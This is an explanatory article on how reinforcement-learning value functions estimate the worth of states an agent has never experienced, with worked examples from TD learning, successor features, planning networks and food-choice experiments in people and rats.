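# How a learned value function can give an agent new goals: predicting the worth of states it has never experienced

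## Reward, value and the question of where new goals come from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or robot that acts in some environment) learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Many such agents learn a value function, which estimates how much future reward a situation leads to. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the same framework to model how animals and people learn and choose. Standard versions take the agent's goal as given, but the value function suggests one way an agent could set itself a goal that nobody gave it. The function gives an estimate even for a situation the agent has only imagined, so the agent could imagine a state, estimate that its value is high, and pursue it.

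Reward can reinforce only what has happened. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting will sit more often, but a biscuit cannot reinforce a trick the dog has never tried. Yet people study for professions they have never practised and save for houses they have never lived in. Some machines also choose their own goals. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the word "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that generate their own goals and learning signals, and it treats choosing goals as largely separate from learning how to reach them. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (2022) describes such agents in environments that supply no reward, where they move from easier goals to harder ones and should ideally combine known goals into new ones. These agents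 show that a machine can pick its own goals, but they have a built-in mechanism for doing so. They do not show whether an agent with only a history of reward and an estimate of value would also come to pick its own goals.

### Reward, discounting and value

A state is a description of the agent's situation at one moment, an action is something the agent can do there, and reward is the number it receives after doing it. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The value of a state s is the expected sum of the rewards that follow it, discounted in this way:

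V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

The expectation depends on the agent's policy, meaning its way of acting, because the same state is worth more to an agent that acts well afterward.

Suppose a corridor has three rooms with food at the far end, and an agent receives a reward of 10 when it walks out of the third room. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the third room has a value of 10, the second a value of 9 and the first a value of 8.1. The first two rooms give no reward, but they have value because they lead to the food. An agent that compared only immediate rewards would have no reason to prefer the second room to a dead end with no food. There would be no values without rewards, but a far-sighted agent needs values to choose where to go.

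### How experience changes the estimate

No one gives the agent the correct values, so it has to build them up from what happens to it. Sutton (1988) introduced the classical technique, temporal-difference learning, whose training examples come straight from the ordinary sequence of sensory input, with no special supervisor. Each time the agent moves from a state s to a next state s′ and receives a reward r on the way, it makes one correction:

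V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The quantity in the bracket is the temporal-difference error. It is the difference between the old estimate for s and a slightly better informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. The step size α sets the fraction of this error that the agent corrects in each update.

Suppose α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The agent leaves a state that it values at 2, receives no reward, and arrives in a state that it values at 5. The better informed estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the error is 2.5. The update adds a tenth of that error, 0.25, which raises V(s) from 2 to 2.25. If the agent makes the same move ten times in all, and V(s′) stays at 5, V(s) rises to about 3.63, and it would get closer to 4.5 with more repetitions.

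That calculation involved no reward. The estimate rose because another estimate was higher, and this is how value spreads back from the places where reward occurs. In the corridor, with every value starting at zero and the same α and γ, the first walk raises only the third room, to 1. The second walk raises the second room to 0.09, and the first room stays at zero until the third walk, when it rises to 0.0081. With repeated walks, the values of the third, second and first rooms grow towards 10, 9 and 8.1.

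An important limit for new goals is that the rule directly corrects the estimate for a state only when the agent passes through that state. If the agent has never been in a state, no temporal-difference error has occurred there, so the value function's estimate for it must come from what the agent learned elsewhere.

### Actor, critic and world model

In many designs, the value function trains alongside an actor, the learned part of the agent that selects actions, and is usually called the critic. Both learn from the same temporal-difference error. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate implied, the error is positive, and the update makes the actor more likely to take that action again in that state. The critic's estimate also shifts to make the next error smaller. Once trained, the actor can select actions without the critic.

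This behaviour is close to what psychologists call habit, in which a familiar situation triggers an action that worked before. To look ahead, an agent also needs a world model, which predicts the state each available action would lead to. The agent can then apply the critic to these predicted states and choose the action that leads to the one with the highest value.

A small maze shows how acting on habit differs from looking ahead. At the first junction a rat can turn left, towards one box with five pellets and one empty box, or right, towards boxes with two and three pellets. After enough runs it goes left and collects five. The experimenter then puts the rat directly into the five-pellet box, which now holds only one pellet. A rat that runs on habit still turns left on its next run, because nothing has changed the link between the first junction and that turn. It will need several disappointing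 runs to unlearn it. A rat that looks ahead can combine its knowledge that left leads to this box with its knowledge that the box now holds one pellet, and turn right on its next run. It has never turned left and found one pellet, so it is acting on a sequence of events that exists only in its model.

Setting a goal takes more than look-ahead. The maze rat compares the few futures its next turns could lead to, while a person who decides to become a doctor keeps one distant state in mind for years and works backwards from it to the steps in between. Training, look-ahead and choosing an explicit goal are different tasks, but the same critic can in principle be used for all three.

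### What "goal" means

Much of the confusion about agents' goals comes from the word "goal", which researchers use for the reward function, learned values and explicit target states.

In standard reinforcement learning the reward function does duty as the goal. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, set out the usual picture: a reward function assigns a number to each possible experience, and the agent's goal is to maximise the accumulated total. Other researchers read goals off the numbers. According to *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), models often treat highly rewarding states as end goals and states of high value as subgoals. In ordinary speech, and in much of psychology, a goal is something else again, a future state that someone has in mind and is trying to bring about. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, compared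 the vocabularies of the two fields and proposed definitions of their own:

| Term | Psychology and neuroscience | Computational reinforcement learning | Molinaro and Collins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The end state that a person or animal strives towards | The objective that the agent optimises | A representation of a future state that the agent is motivated to realise |
| Reward | A positive event that makes a behaviour more likely to recur | The number that the environment returns for an action in a state | A signal of how well the agent is doing by its current goal |
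| Value | Worth, usefulness or importance | Expected long-run reward, discounted | The agent's estimate of the long-term benefit to expect from a state |

From here on, reward and value keep their computational meanings: reward is the signal that the agent actually receives and learns from, and value is the discounted sum of future reward. A goal is a state, or a set of states, that the agent explicitly represents and plans towards. (Molinaro and Collins's definition of reward already contains the goal, which raises the objection that goals determine values and not the other way round.)

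Abel and Ho describe two features of goals in this explicit sense, though not as a strict definition. First, goals control behaviour rationally. This distinguishes them from desires, which may never affect behaviour, and from habits, which can persist when they no longer make sense. Second, goals combine with one another and with new knowledge. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that stretching prevents it. These features explain why a high value is not yet a goal, since an agent can assign high value to many states without planning towards any of them.

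There is also a formal reason to keep explicit goals apart from reward. Abel and Ho restate a theorem from earlier work by Abel and others: some ways of dividing an agent's possible behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable ones cannot be captured by any reward function of the current state. Suppose an agent walks through two rooms and sets a lamp in each to red or green, and the acceptable outcomes are the ones where the lamps match. If reward depends only on the room and the colour chosen there, the value of each plan is the first room's contribution plus the second's. The values of red-red and green-green then have the same sum as those of red-green and green-red, because each sum contains each of the four possible contributions exactly once. The two matching plans therefore cannot both be worth more than both mismatched plans, whatever rewards a designer picks. An agent could still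 represent "matching lamps" as a goal. The result only restricts what reward can express given a particular description of states, since the difficulty disappears if the description of the second room includes the colour of the first lamp.

*Subjective functions* (2025) combines reward, value and target state in a single scheme. The agent selects a goal state g, which fixes a reward function that is 1 when the agent has reached g and 0 otherwise. The agent then learns a value function for that goal, V_g, by the same temporal-difference method. V_g measures how well placed the agent is to reach g, but not whether g is worth choosing. To choose g on the basis of value, the agent has to use V, the value function it learned from its original reward. An agent with an excellent V_g and a badly mistaken V could choose a goal of little worth and reach it efficiently.

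### Two sorts of unseen state

An unseen state is one that the agent has never been in, and there are two quite different ways for a state to qualify.

A state the agent has never experienced may be a new combination of familiar features. Someone who has worked in a bakery and has lived by the sea, but never both at once, can imagine running a bakery in a seaside town. They have had good and bad days with each part of what they imagine. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who combines two goals, running the Boston marathon and avoiding injury, into running the marathon without injury. With the combined goal, the runner still goes out for practice runs but lengthens them only gradually.

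Combining goals differs from combining the behaviours that served each of them, as Abel and Ho illustrate with a rat and some cheese. The rat knows two routes to a big piece of cheese, one by way of a small blue piece and the other by way of a small pink one. Averaging the routes may send it straight to the big piece, past both small ones. To collect all three, it has to form the compound goal first and then plan for it. An agent with only stored habits has no obvious way to do this, which is one reason explicit goals and a world model matter for anything new.

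Other states are new in kind, with features the agent has never experienced. Someone who has always lived in the tropics and is considering a job in the far north has to estimate the worth of snow, frozen lakes and weeks with hardly any daylight, even though none of their past rewards came directly from any of these.

Whether a state is new in kind or only a new combination of familiar features depends on how the agent describes its situations. Our northbound traveller has been in a cold store and has sat through power cuts, and so might treat the northern winter as a new combination of cold and dark rather than as something new in kind. But the traveller cannot check from home whether that description captures what a northern winter is like. Similarly, a machine cannot check, before it experiences a new situation, whether its learned features include the ones that make that situation good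 or bad.

### From an imagined state to a goal

Molinaro and Collins propose that choosing a goal is a value-based decision like any other, and that the values come from direct experience or inference. Their example is someone who decides to become a doctor partly because of the salary and the comforts it would bring, without having experienced either. They also cite findings that people can construct a value on the spot for an outcome they have not yet experienced, using its features and what they already know.

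Together, these parts form a process that an agent could run from beginning to end. First, a generator proposes a candidate state, such as the shop on the seafront that the would-be baker pictures. The critic then scores it, but a value of 4.3 is useful only in comparison with the values of the alternatives. Next, the agent checks reachability, the probability of getting to that state within a given time. The baker would need savings, a lease and perhaps three years. If the candidate still looks better than the others, the agent commits to it as a goal and plans around it. Finally, the agent learns from the result. Once the shop opens, the takings and the four o'clock mornings provide actual reward, and temporal-difference errors start to correct the original estimate. Until that last step, the calculation includes no reward from the shop, so the baker signs the lease based on a predicted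 value for a state they have never experienced.

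## How a value function scores a state the agent has never been in

Whether an agent can predict the value of something like the baker's shop, and how much to trust the prediction, depends on how the agent stores what it has learned.

### Tables and features

The simplest value function is a table with one entry per state. For the corridor with three rooms, it has three entries, and each temporal-difference update changes only one of them. If a builder adds a fourth room and the agent never enters it, that room's entry keeps the number the designer initially gave it, usually zero, no matter how often the agent walks through the other three rooms. The agent can look this number up, but it contains no information about the room.

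Most interesting problems have far too many states for a table anyway. The usual alternative is to describe each state by its features, such as the presence of food or the distance to a wall, and to calculate the value from those. The simplest calculation is a weighted sum:

V(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …

Here each x is a feature of the state and each w is a weight that the agent learns. The temporal-difference error now corrects the weights instead of a table entry:

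wᵢ ← wᵢ + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]xᵢ(s)

Each update adjusts only the weights of features present in the current state, because an absent feature has x = 0. Adjusting a feature's weight changes the estimate for every other state with that feature, including states the agent has never visited.

Take an agent with two features, A and B, and write a = 1 when A is present and b = 1 when B is present. For the would-be baker, A could be working in a bakery and B living by the sea. In the agent's experience, states with A alone have been worth 4, states with B alone have been worth 3, and states with neither have been worth 0. It has never had both. A weighted sum fits this history with weights of 4 and 3, and gives the untried combination a value of 7. But the same history also fits a formula with an extra term for having A and B together:

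| State | Value in experience | 4a + 3b | 4a + 3b − 6ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B alone | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A and B together | none | 7 | 1 |

Both formulas exactly match everything the agent has experienced. The −6 could be any other number c and the formula would still match, but its estimate for the combination would be 7 + c. More experience of A alone or B alone cannot determine c, because the product ab is zero in all of those states.

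The prediction of 7 comes from the form of the learner. A weighted sum of a and b has no term for the combination, so it can only add their separate contributions. Suppose the designer includes a term for the combination, ab, and starts its weight at zero. The update rule never changes that weight, because ab has been zero in every state so far, and the agent again predicts 7. If the weight started at −6, the agent would predict 1, and nothing in its experience would contradict either prediction.

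Even with a weighted sum, the score depends on which features the designer chooses. A designer could describe the same states by two other features, "A is present" and "exactly one of A and B is present". The weights that fit the agent's history are then 1 and 3. A alone scores 1 + 3 = 4, B alone scores 3, and the combination scores 1, because the second feature is absent when both are present. Two agents with the same past and the same learning rule can therefore disagree by 6 about a state that neither has visited.

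Either agent could be right. If holidaymakers queue for fresh bread, the seaside bakery may be worth more than the sum of its parts. If the town empties every October, 1 may be closer. *Reinforcement Learning with Features*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, notes that a weighted sum often works well, but the designer has to find adequate features, which is often a difficult engineering problem. *RL with Generalization* (2023), from the textbook's third edition, adds that learners of this kind need more information about the domain than learners given only the states and the possible actions. The agent's judgement of a new state is therefore partly the designer's earlier judgement about which features matter and how they combine.

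### Features that a neural network learns

A neural network can learn its features instead of receiving them from a designer. In the common arrangement, the network turns a raw description of the state, such as an image, into a list of numbers φ(s), and a final layer computes a value from that list:

V(s) = w · φ(s)

The dot means multiplying each number in the list by its weight and adding the results. Training adjusts both the weights and how the network computes φ. If a new state produces nearly the same φ as some familiar states, it gets nearly the same value. The assumption is that the features that predicted value during training also capture what matters about the new state.

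States that produce similar features in the network often have similar value. A robot that has learned to value a charged battery in ten rooms will probably value one in an eleventh, provided that its features respond to the battery and not to the wallpaper. The prediction fails when two states produce similar features but differ in some respect that never mattered before. For the traveller from the tropics, a northern winter may produce much the same features as an hour in a cold store, although the winter lasts for months.

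A network can represent interactions such as the ab term, so its output for the two-feature problem need not be 7. That output depends on its architecture, its starting weights and the rest of its training. If it was trained on many other pairs of features, and the value of a pair was usually the sum of the two separate values, it may apply the same pattern to A and B. Learned features spare the designer from choosing them, but make it harder to see which assumption produced a particular score. They also have a practical drawback, and *RL with Generalization* recommends a linear function for smaller problems. An agent that seeks high scores also tends to find states that its network overestimates, a problem that has its own research literature and remedies.

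### Value functions that take the goal as an input

So far the value function has had one input, the state. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained a single network that takes a state s and a goal g and estimates how much reward an agent in s can expect if it pursues g. They wanted the network to generalise over goals as ordinary value functions generalise over states, so that it could estimate the expected reward for a goal the agent had never pursued.

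One version of the design computes a short list of numbers u(s) for the state and another z(g) for the goal, and combines them:

V(s, g) = u(s) · z(g)

To train the value function, Schaul and colleagues put known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They looked for a short list of numbers for each state and each goal, such that multiplying a state's list by a goal's list reproduced the value in the table. They then trained one network to produce the list for any state and another to produce the list for any goal.

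A small table shows why this fills gaps. Suppose the goal "garden" has a value of 0.8 from the kitchen and 0.6 from the hall, while "street" has a value of 0.4 from the kitchen and no known value from the hall. If one number per state and one per goal are enough to explain the table, "street" is always worth half as much as "garden", so the missing value is 0.3. With two numbers per state and two per goal, any value would fit. The estimate of 0.3 comes from assuming that the table has a simple structure, much as the 7 came from assuming that values add.

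The assumption held up well for goals that lay among the training goals. Schaul and colleagues trained the network on a random half of the possible goals in a small grid world with deadly lava blocks, and found that its values for the other half were good enough to act on. The assumption held less well in a harder test, a maze of four rooms with training goals in three of them and test goals in the fourth. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0% and optimal behaviour 100%, the agent scored 24%, give or take 8 points.

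The network's training data also included states in the fourth room, though never as goals. The parts of the network that processed states and goals shared some features, so what it had learned about being in the room could help it estimate the value of heading there. We can therefore infer little from this result about a room the agent has never entered.

The same paper includes a test in the video game *Ms. Pacman*, where each goal was to eat a particular pellet. A network trained on the value functions for 29 pellets produced values for five others that resembled those learned directly, although the comparison is mainly visual. Even an inaccurate first estimate can greatly reduce later learning. In a three-room lava world, a network already trained on other goals performed well on new ones after about 1,000 more samples, while a network starting from scratch needed 100,000.

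For an agent that sets its own goals, the meaning of V(s, g) matters as much as its accuracy. Schaul and colleagues point out that when the reward is 1 for reaching g and 0 otherwise, V(s, g) approximates the discounted probability of getting from s to g. This roughly measures how reachable g is, so it would help the baker judge whether opening the shop is feasible. Like V_g in *Subjective functions*, it does not measure whether the goal is worth choosing, and Schaul and colleagues explicitly "side-step the thorny issue of where goals come from".

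### Successor features

Another approach separates what will happen from how much it matters. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, begin by writing the reward for a step as a weighted sum of features of that step:

r = φ · w

The features φ might be the amounts of water and food that the agent gets, and the weights w say how much reward each unit brings. For each state s and action a, the agent learns to predict the discounted total of each feature that will follow if it takes that action and then keeps to a particular policy:

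ψ(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]

These totals are the successor features. Multiplying them by the reward weights gives the action value Q(s, a), which is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Temporal-difference learning can estimate ψ, because ψ obeys the same recursive rule as an ordinary value function, with features in place of rewards.

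Suppose an animal has learned that the path to the left leads to a discounted total of 5 units of water and 1 of food, and the path to the right to 1 of water and 4 of food. When it is hungry, a unit of food is worth 1 and a unit of water 0.2. The left path then has a value of 5 × 0.2 + 1 × 1 = 2, and the right path 1 × 0.2 + 4 × 1 = 4.2. When it is thirsty, the weights swap, and the values become 5.2 and 1.8. The animal can switch its preference to the left path without walking either path again, because only the weights have changed. Barreto and colleagues give hunger and thirst as an example of this kind of shift, along with a factory whose production line is stable but whose product prices change.

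An agent with several old policies can also combine them. For each available action, it uses the new weights to estimate the value of taking that action and then following each old policy. It then picks the action with the highest estimate. Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement, and they prove that the resulting behaviour is at least as good as the best of the old policies, less a penalty for errors in the estimates. If no estimate is off by more than ε, the penalty is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and errors of up to 0.1, this limit is 2, so small errors can matter a good deal to a far-sighted agent. In their experiments on navigation tasks and a simulated robotic arm, the method did significantly better than the alternatives.

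The guarantee for successor features holds before the agent has learned anything on the new task, but Barreto and colleagues change only the reward and keep the environment the same, so the agent is revaluing familiar consequences. To score a state it has never been in, the agent also has to estimate what would follow from that state. It has to generalise from other states to do this, so the estimate again depends on the features.

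The reward weights have a similar limitation. If φ contains only a and b, no choice of weights can express a bonus or a penalty for having both. A designer can always include the reward itself among the features, which is why Barreto and colleagues say their reward formula is not restrictive, but this does not help an agent that has yet to find out the reward for the combination. The later paper *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extended the performance guarantees to tasks whose rewards no weighting of the features reproduces exactly, and reported that the method produced good policies on unseen tasks almost instantaneously.

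Successor features do make it easier to see where a score came from. The baker may be wrong about what running the shop involves, such as how many early mornings it requires, or may predict the mornings correctly but misjudge how unpleasant they will be. These errors occur in different parts of the calculation, so the agent can correct one without relearning the other.

### Looking ahead before estimating

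An agent with a world model need not apply its value function to the new state directly. It can predict what would follow, add up the predicted rewards, and use the value function only at the end:

V(s₀) ≈ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

The agent calculates this for different sequences of actions and keeps the highest result. Chess programs do something similar when they search possible moves and evaluate the position at the end of each line.

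An agent can estimate the value of an unfamiliar state by looking ahead to familiar states it would lead to. The baker has never run a seafront shop, but can work out that it would mean rent on the first of the month, queues on Saturdays and a certain amount in the bank by spring. The baker has experienced some of these, so the value function can score them more reliably than the shop as a whole.

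Discounting also reduces the effect of an error in the final state's estimated value. If that estimate is off by 5 and γ = 0.9, the total is off by 4.5 with one step of look-ahead, about 1.7 with ten steps and about 0.6 with twenty. With a perfect model, searching deeper therefore usually leads to better choices. Gerald Tesauro saw this in TD-Gammon, his backgammon program, which learned its value function by playing against itself. Searching deeper improved its moves but made each one take longer.

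Look-ahead helps most when a new state has familiar consequences. The rules of backgammon give an exact model of everything except the opponent's choices. An agent that has learned its model from experience has to extrapolate with the model as well as the value function, and errors can build up from one predicted step to the next. The rewards in the formula are also predictions. The traveller from the tropics might forecast the hours of darkness in January to the minute and still have no idea how unpleasant they would be.

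### How a new idea gets its value from old concepts

The methods above don't specify what counts as a state when a person imagines something. Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of AI systems that work like the human brain, proposes that the brain's value function scores thoughts. In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* he uses "valence" for the number the brain assigns to a person's current thought. A thought with positive valence tends to stay, and the person is likely to carry it out if it is a plan, while a thought with negative valence tends to give way to another. The part of the brain that learns from experience to predict this number plays the role of the critic.

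On this account, a new thought gets its value from the pieces it contains. Byrnes's example is the thought of a teddy bear on your bed. Even if you have never seen the bear there, the thought's valence depends on how you feel about this particular bear, teddy bears in general, fuzzy things and things on your bed, with more weight on whichever you are attending to. Similarly, someone who thinks up a stethoscope with a built-in laser has never seen one, but already has some attitude to stethoscopes, lasers and clever inventions.

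Byrnes describes the combination as roughly linear, sometimes as a sum of the pieces and sometimes as a weighted average. The difference may not matter much for familiar thoughts, but it does for new ones. In the two-feature example, adding gives 7 and an equally weighted average gives 3.5, and both rules fit the agent's history. A full explanation of how a new idea gets its value from old ones therefore has to include the rule for combining their values, and nobody has established what rule the brain uses.

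Some thoughts also seem to break the linear rule. Someone who hates traffic jams is pleased by the thought of avoiding one, though the thought contains a concept they dislike. In a revision of June 2026, Byrnes answers that a person who thinks about avoiding traffic is mostly picturing clear roads, which they like. For social cases, such as enjoying the thought of an enemy's defeat, he argues that an innate drive overrides the learned estimate, so only the estimate has to be linear. These replies may be right, but they make the claim hard to test. Without a way to list the concepts in a thought beforehand, one can nearly always find a list whose values add up to the observed reaction. Byrnes grants that he has not justified the linear model in detail. He expects a weaker version to be enough for most of what he wants to explain, with values adding up approximately and under some circumstances.

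He uses a cake to illustrate how a past reward can lead to a future goal. In his example, he ate a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake, two years ago, and it was delicious. Just before the first bite, his brain assigned only a mildly positive value to what was about to happen. The taste then triggered a strong reward from circuits he takes to be innate, and his brain corrected its estimate because of the mismatch.

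Byrnes supposes that the input to the value function includes the concepts active in the person's world model, such as "myself eating prinsesstårta". The correction raises the value of that concept, and any later thought that activates it gains some of that value. If the input had been only the sights and smells of that afternoon, the correction would have raised only the value of sitting at that table with that fork. With the concept as input, a person can think of eating the cake at next month's birthday, in a house they have not yet visited, and the thought will appeal to them even though no such event has happened.

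Byrnes explains how an appealing thought becomes a plan by describing a sequence of thoughts: idly musing about the cake, thinking of a possible way to get some, deciding to get it, and finally bringing a forkful to the mouth. Over a lifetime, people learn that thoughts late in such a sequence often come just before the real thing, and that early ones often come just before later ones. Temporal-difference learning spreads value back along the sequence, so a firm plan to get the cake comes to feel better than a daydream about it. Each step towards the cake then brings a small rise in value, which keeps the person moving in that direction. A single slice can support the new plan because the person has already learned from many earlier episodes that planning helps them get what they want.

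One difficulty is explaining how the brain tells a plan from a daydream. Byrnes used to suggest that a more "real" thought activates the concept of the cake more strongly. But vividly imagining the taste surely activates that concept more than looking up the nearest cash machine does, even though looking up the machine is the step that leads to getting cake. In January 2026, Byrnes stopped committing to a particular signal. He now says only that the brain must contain something that distinguishes viable plans from fantasies, since people can tell them apart, and that the value function can learn to use it.

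*social agency*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the explanation more fundamentally, arguing that Byrnes does not plan with a world model when he orders a cake. Instead, he has learned from other people to associate hunger, or thoughts of food, with ordering some. This is quite plausible for an everyday purchase, and the cake example alone cannot decide between the accounts. They differ in how well they explain what a person does when the usual steps are unavailable. If the only bakery that sells the cake has closed and the person works out how to bake one from a Swedish recipe using a dictionary, a learned association between hunger and ordering explains very little of that behavior. It may still explain why the person thought of ordering first. One way to study the underlying question experimentally is to offer animals or people foods they have never tasted.

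### How well learned values carry over in practice

In automated planning, researchers can make problems larger while keeping the rules the same. In the Blocksworld domain, for example, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern, and adding blocks makes it harder. Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, trained neural networks on optimal solutions to small problems from ten such domains, then tested them on larger and larger problems.

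One study compared networks that estimate the value of a state with networks that estimate the value of an action. Here, a value is the cost of finishing the task, so lower is better. An agent with state values looks at the state each action would lead to, adds the cost of the action, and picks the lowest total. An agent with action values is much faster because it scores each action from the current state alone. Across the three types of network, the state-value method took 4 to 18 times as long on average.

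Under ordinary supervised training, state values transferred better than action values for the relational graph network, the type of network that did best overall. This network represents the objects in a problem and the relations between them, and adds up what it computes about each object, so it can handle more objects than the training problems contained. Each result in the table below is the largest problem size tested before the success rate fell below 30%, or 100 if it never did. The last column shows action values trained with a correction that Müller and colleagues introduced.

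| Domain | Largest training problem | State values | Ordinary action values | Corrected action values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 16 | 52 | 5 | 54 |
| Childsnack | 38 | 71 | 16 | 100 |
| Ferry | 25 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Transport | 38 | 72 | 46 | 100 |
| Logistics | 40 | 47 | 50 | 100 |
| Floortile | 18 | 8 | 8 | 60 |

In Blocksworld, state values still worked on problems more than three times as large as any in training. Across the ten domains, they generalised better than ordinary action values in seven, tied in two and did slightly worse in Logistics. Neither kind worked in Floortile, even on problems within the training size range. The advantage was much less clear with the other two types of network. State values led in five domains and action values in four with one of them, and each led in four with the other. So the advantage of state values depends on how the network represents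 a problem.

Ordinary action values performed poorly because the networks had to estimate values missing from their training data, as they must for unseen states. The data came from optimal plans, so they included the correct value of each action the planner took but no values for the actions it passed over. The networks fitted these data well, with an average error equivalent to between about 0.5 and 2.2 steps. But they gave nearly the same value to the other actions, and an agent that cannot tell the best action from the rest chooses more or less at random. The low training error did not show that the estimates for untried actions were accurate.

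State-value agents avoided this partly because the rules of the domain gave them the exact result of every action, so they did not have to learn what an action does. The comparison is therefore partly between agents with look-ahead and agents without it. The networks also learned from exact solutions, not from their own rewards. The larger problems were new arrangements of familiar kinds of object, so none of the results involves a new kind of state.

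Müller and colleagues corrected the action values by adding a penalty during training whenever the network's estimated cost for an untaken action fell below a certain limit. In the simplest version, the limit is one more than the cost of the best plan from that state. With the penalty, action values did better than state values. On a separate set of difficult competition problems from seven domains, action values solved about 58% on average, and about 60% with a more informative limit. State values solved 27%, and LAMA-first, an established planning program, solved 55%. The penalty is not always accurate, because an action the planner didn't take can be just as good as the one it took. It still improved the network's choices, because it provided some guidance on actions for which the training data had no values.

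## What experiments on animals and people show about valuing the unexperienced

Experimenters can control what an animal or person has experienced, so they can test whether brains assign value to things the subject has never had. Many of these tests use food, because it is easy to make a new food and see whether the subject wants it.

### New combinations of familiar foods

In 2013, neuroscientists at University College London made up 13 foods, including tea jelly, beetroot custard, and a raspberry and avocado smoothie, from pairs of ingredients that their volunteers knew separately but had never tasted together. Nineteen volunteers could look at the new foods but not taste or smell them. In a brain scanner, they made 78 choices between pairs of these foods, having agreed to eat the food they chose on one randomly selected trial. An auction afterwards measured how much they would pay for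 each food.

Their choices were about as consistent as those of 19 other volunteers who had tasted every food beforehand. In both groups, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex varied with the value of the chosen food. Activity in this region, at the front of the brain, tracks value in many experiments.

Brain cells respond less strongly to something they have just responded to, and the team used this to find out where the values came from. Each volunteer learned to associate abstract shapes with two of the new foods and their four ingredients, then imagined each food when its shape appeared. If imagining tea jelly reuses the memory of tea, the response to tea jelly should be weaker just after tea than just after avocado. Early in the session, this happened in both the medial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation.

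The ingredients of each new food also became linked. In the medial prefrontal cortex, the response to tea was weaker after jelly than after avocado, although these volunteers had never tasted tea and jelly together. The link was stronger in people who valued the new foods more (correlations of 0.47 in the medial prefrontal cortex and 0.58 in the hippocampus), but its strength had almost no relation to how much they valued the ingredients. This suggests that the memories of both ingredients were active while a person worked out what the combination was worth.

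Tasting the foods once seemed to make much of this work unnecessary. In volunteers who had tried them, imagining an ingredient had less effect on the response to the new food. The difference was clear in the hippocampus (p = 0.003) and borderline in the medial prefrontal cortex (p = 0.053). The effect also faded over the hour of scanning in people who had tasted nothing, while their medial prefrontal cortex continued to track value. They may have imagined the foods often enough to form memories of them.

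The experiment supports the idea that a brain can estimate the value of an untried combination by putting together what it knows about the parts. But the experimenters proposed the foods, so it doesn't show how anyone would think of tea jelly. It also provides little evidence about how accurate the estimates are. The two groups gave similar average values to the foods they imagined, as one would expect if estimates made without tasting were roughly right, but with groups of only 19, a real difference could have been missed.

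The brain measurements also don't reveal the rule for combining values. *Chimpanzees Predict the Hedonic Outcome of Novel Taste Combinations* offers a hint from a study in which apes and people chose between new mixes of tastes. When two mixes were about equally good, people often avoided the one with their least favourite ingredient. They would have had no preference if they were just adding or averaging the values of the ingredients, so the worst ingredient may get extra weight. The apes seemed to do this less, but the samples were small and the researchers drew no firm conclusion. They note that some people may simply have disliked that ingredient more than the experiment could measure.

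People may also construct values for foods they know well. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (2024) reanalysed the choices of 30 people who had first said what they would pay for each of 60 snacks. The snacks' values shifted during the session, which the paper attributes to people searching their memories for reasons to want a snack each time they chose. This is compatible with the London result if people consult their memories about any food but need to combine separate memories only for a new one.

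### A cue for disgust that becomes attractive

The London volunteers valued new foods while in a familiar bodily state. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested what happens when an animal's needs change in a way it has never experienced.

Researchers fitted 12 rats with a tube that could deliver liquid straight into the mouth. Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall, accompanied by its own sound, a squirt of salt solution about three times as salty as seawater followed. A second lever signalled sugar solution, and a third signalled nothing. The liquid arrived whatever the rats did. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

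After at least 50 of these pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate severe salt deficiency. Laboratory rats almost never experience this state, because their normal diet contains plenty of salt. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers as before. Over 80% of the rats also licked their paws or stuck out their tongues towards the end of the signal, as rats do when something tastes good. Once their salt balance had recovered, the lever lost its attraction and some of the old repulsion returned.

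A stored value cannot produce this reversal. Suppose training has given the lever a weight of −4. The rat has never been salt-deficient, so the weights for the deficiency and for its combination with the lever are still at their starting value of zero, like the weight of ab in the two-feature example. The predicted value therefore remains −4, and the rat should retreat from the lever. Temporal-difference errors could raise the estimate only after the rat had tasted salt while deficient and liked it, and no rat had done so when it first saw the lever in that state.

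Evolution could have prepared rats to value the taste of salt during a deficiency. A rat would then need to have learned only that the lever means a salty taste. Evolution cannot have given the term for the combination a large positive starting weight, because the experimenters chose the link between this lever and salt arbitrarily.

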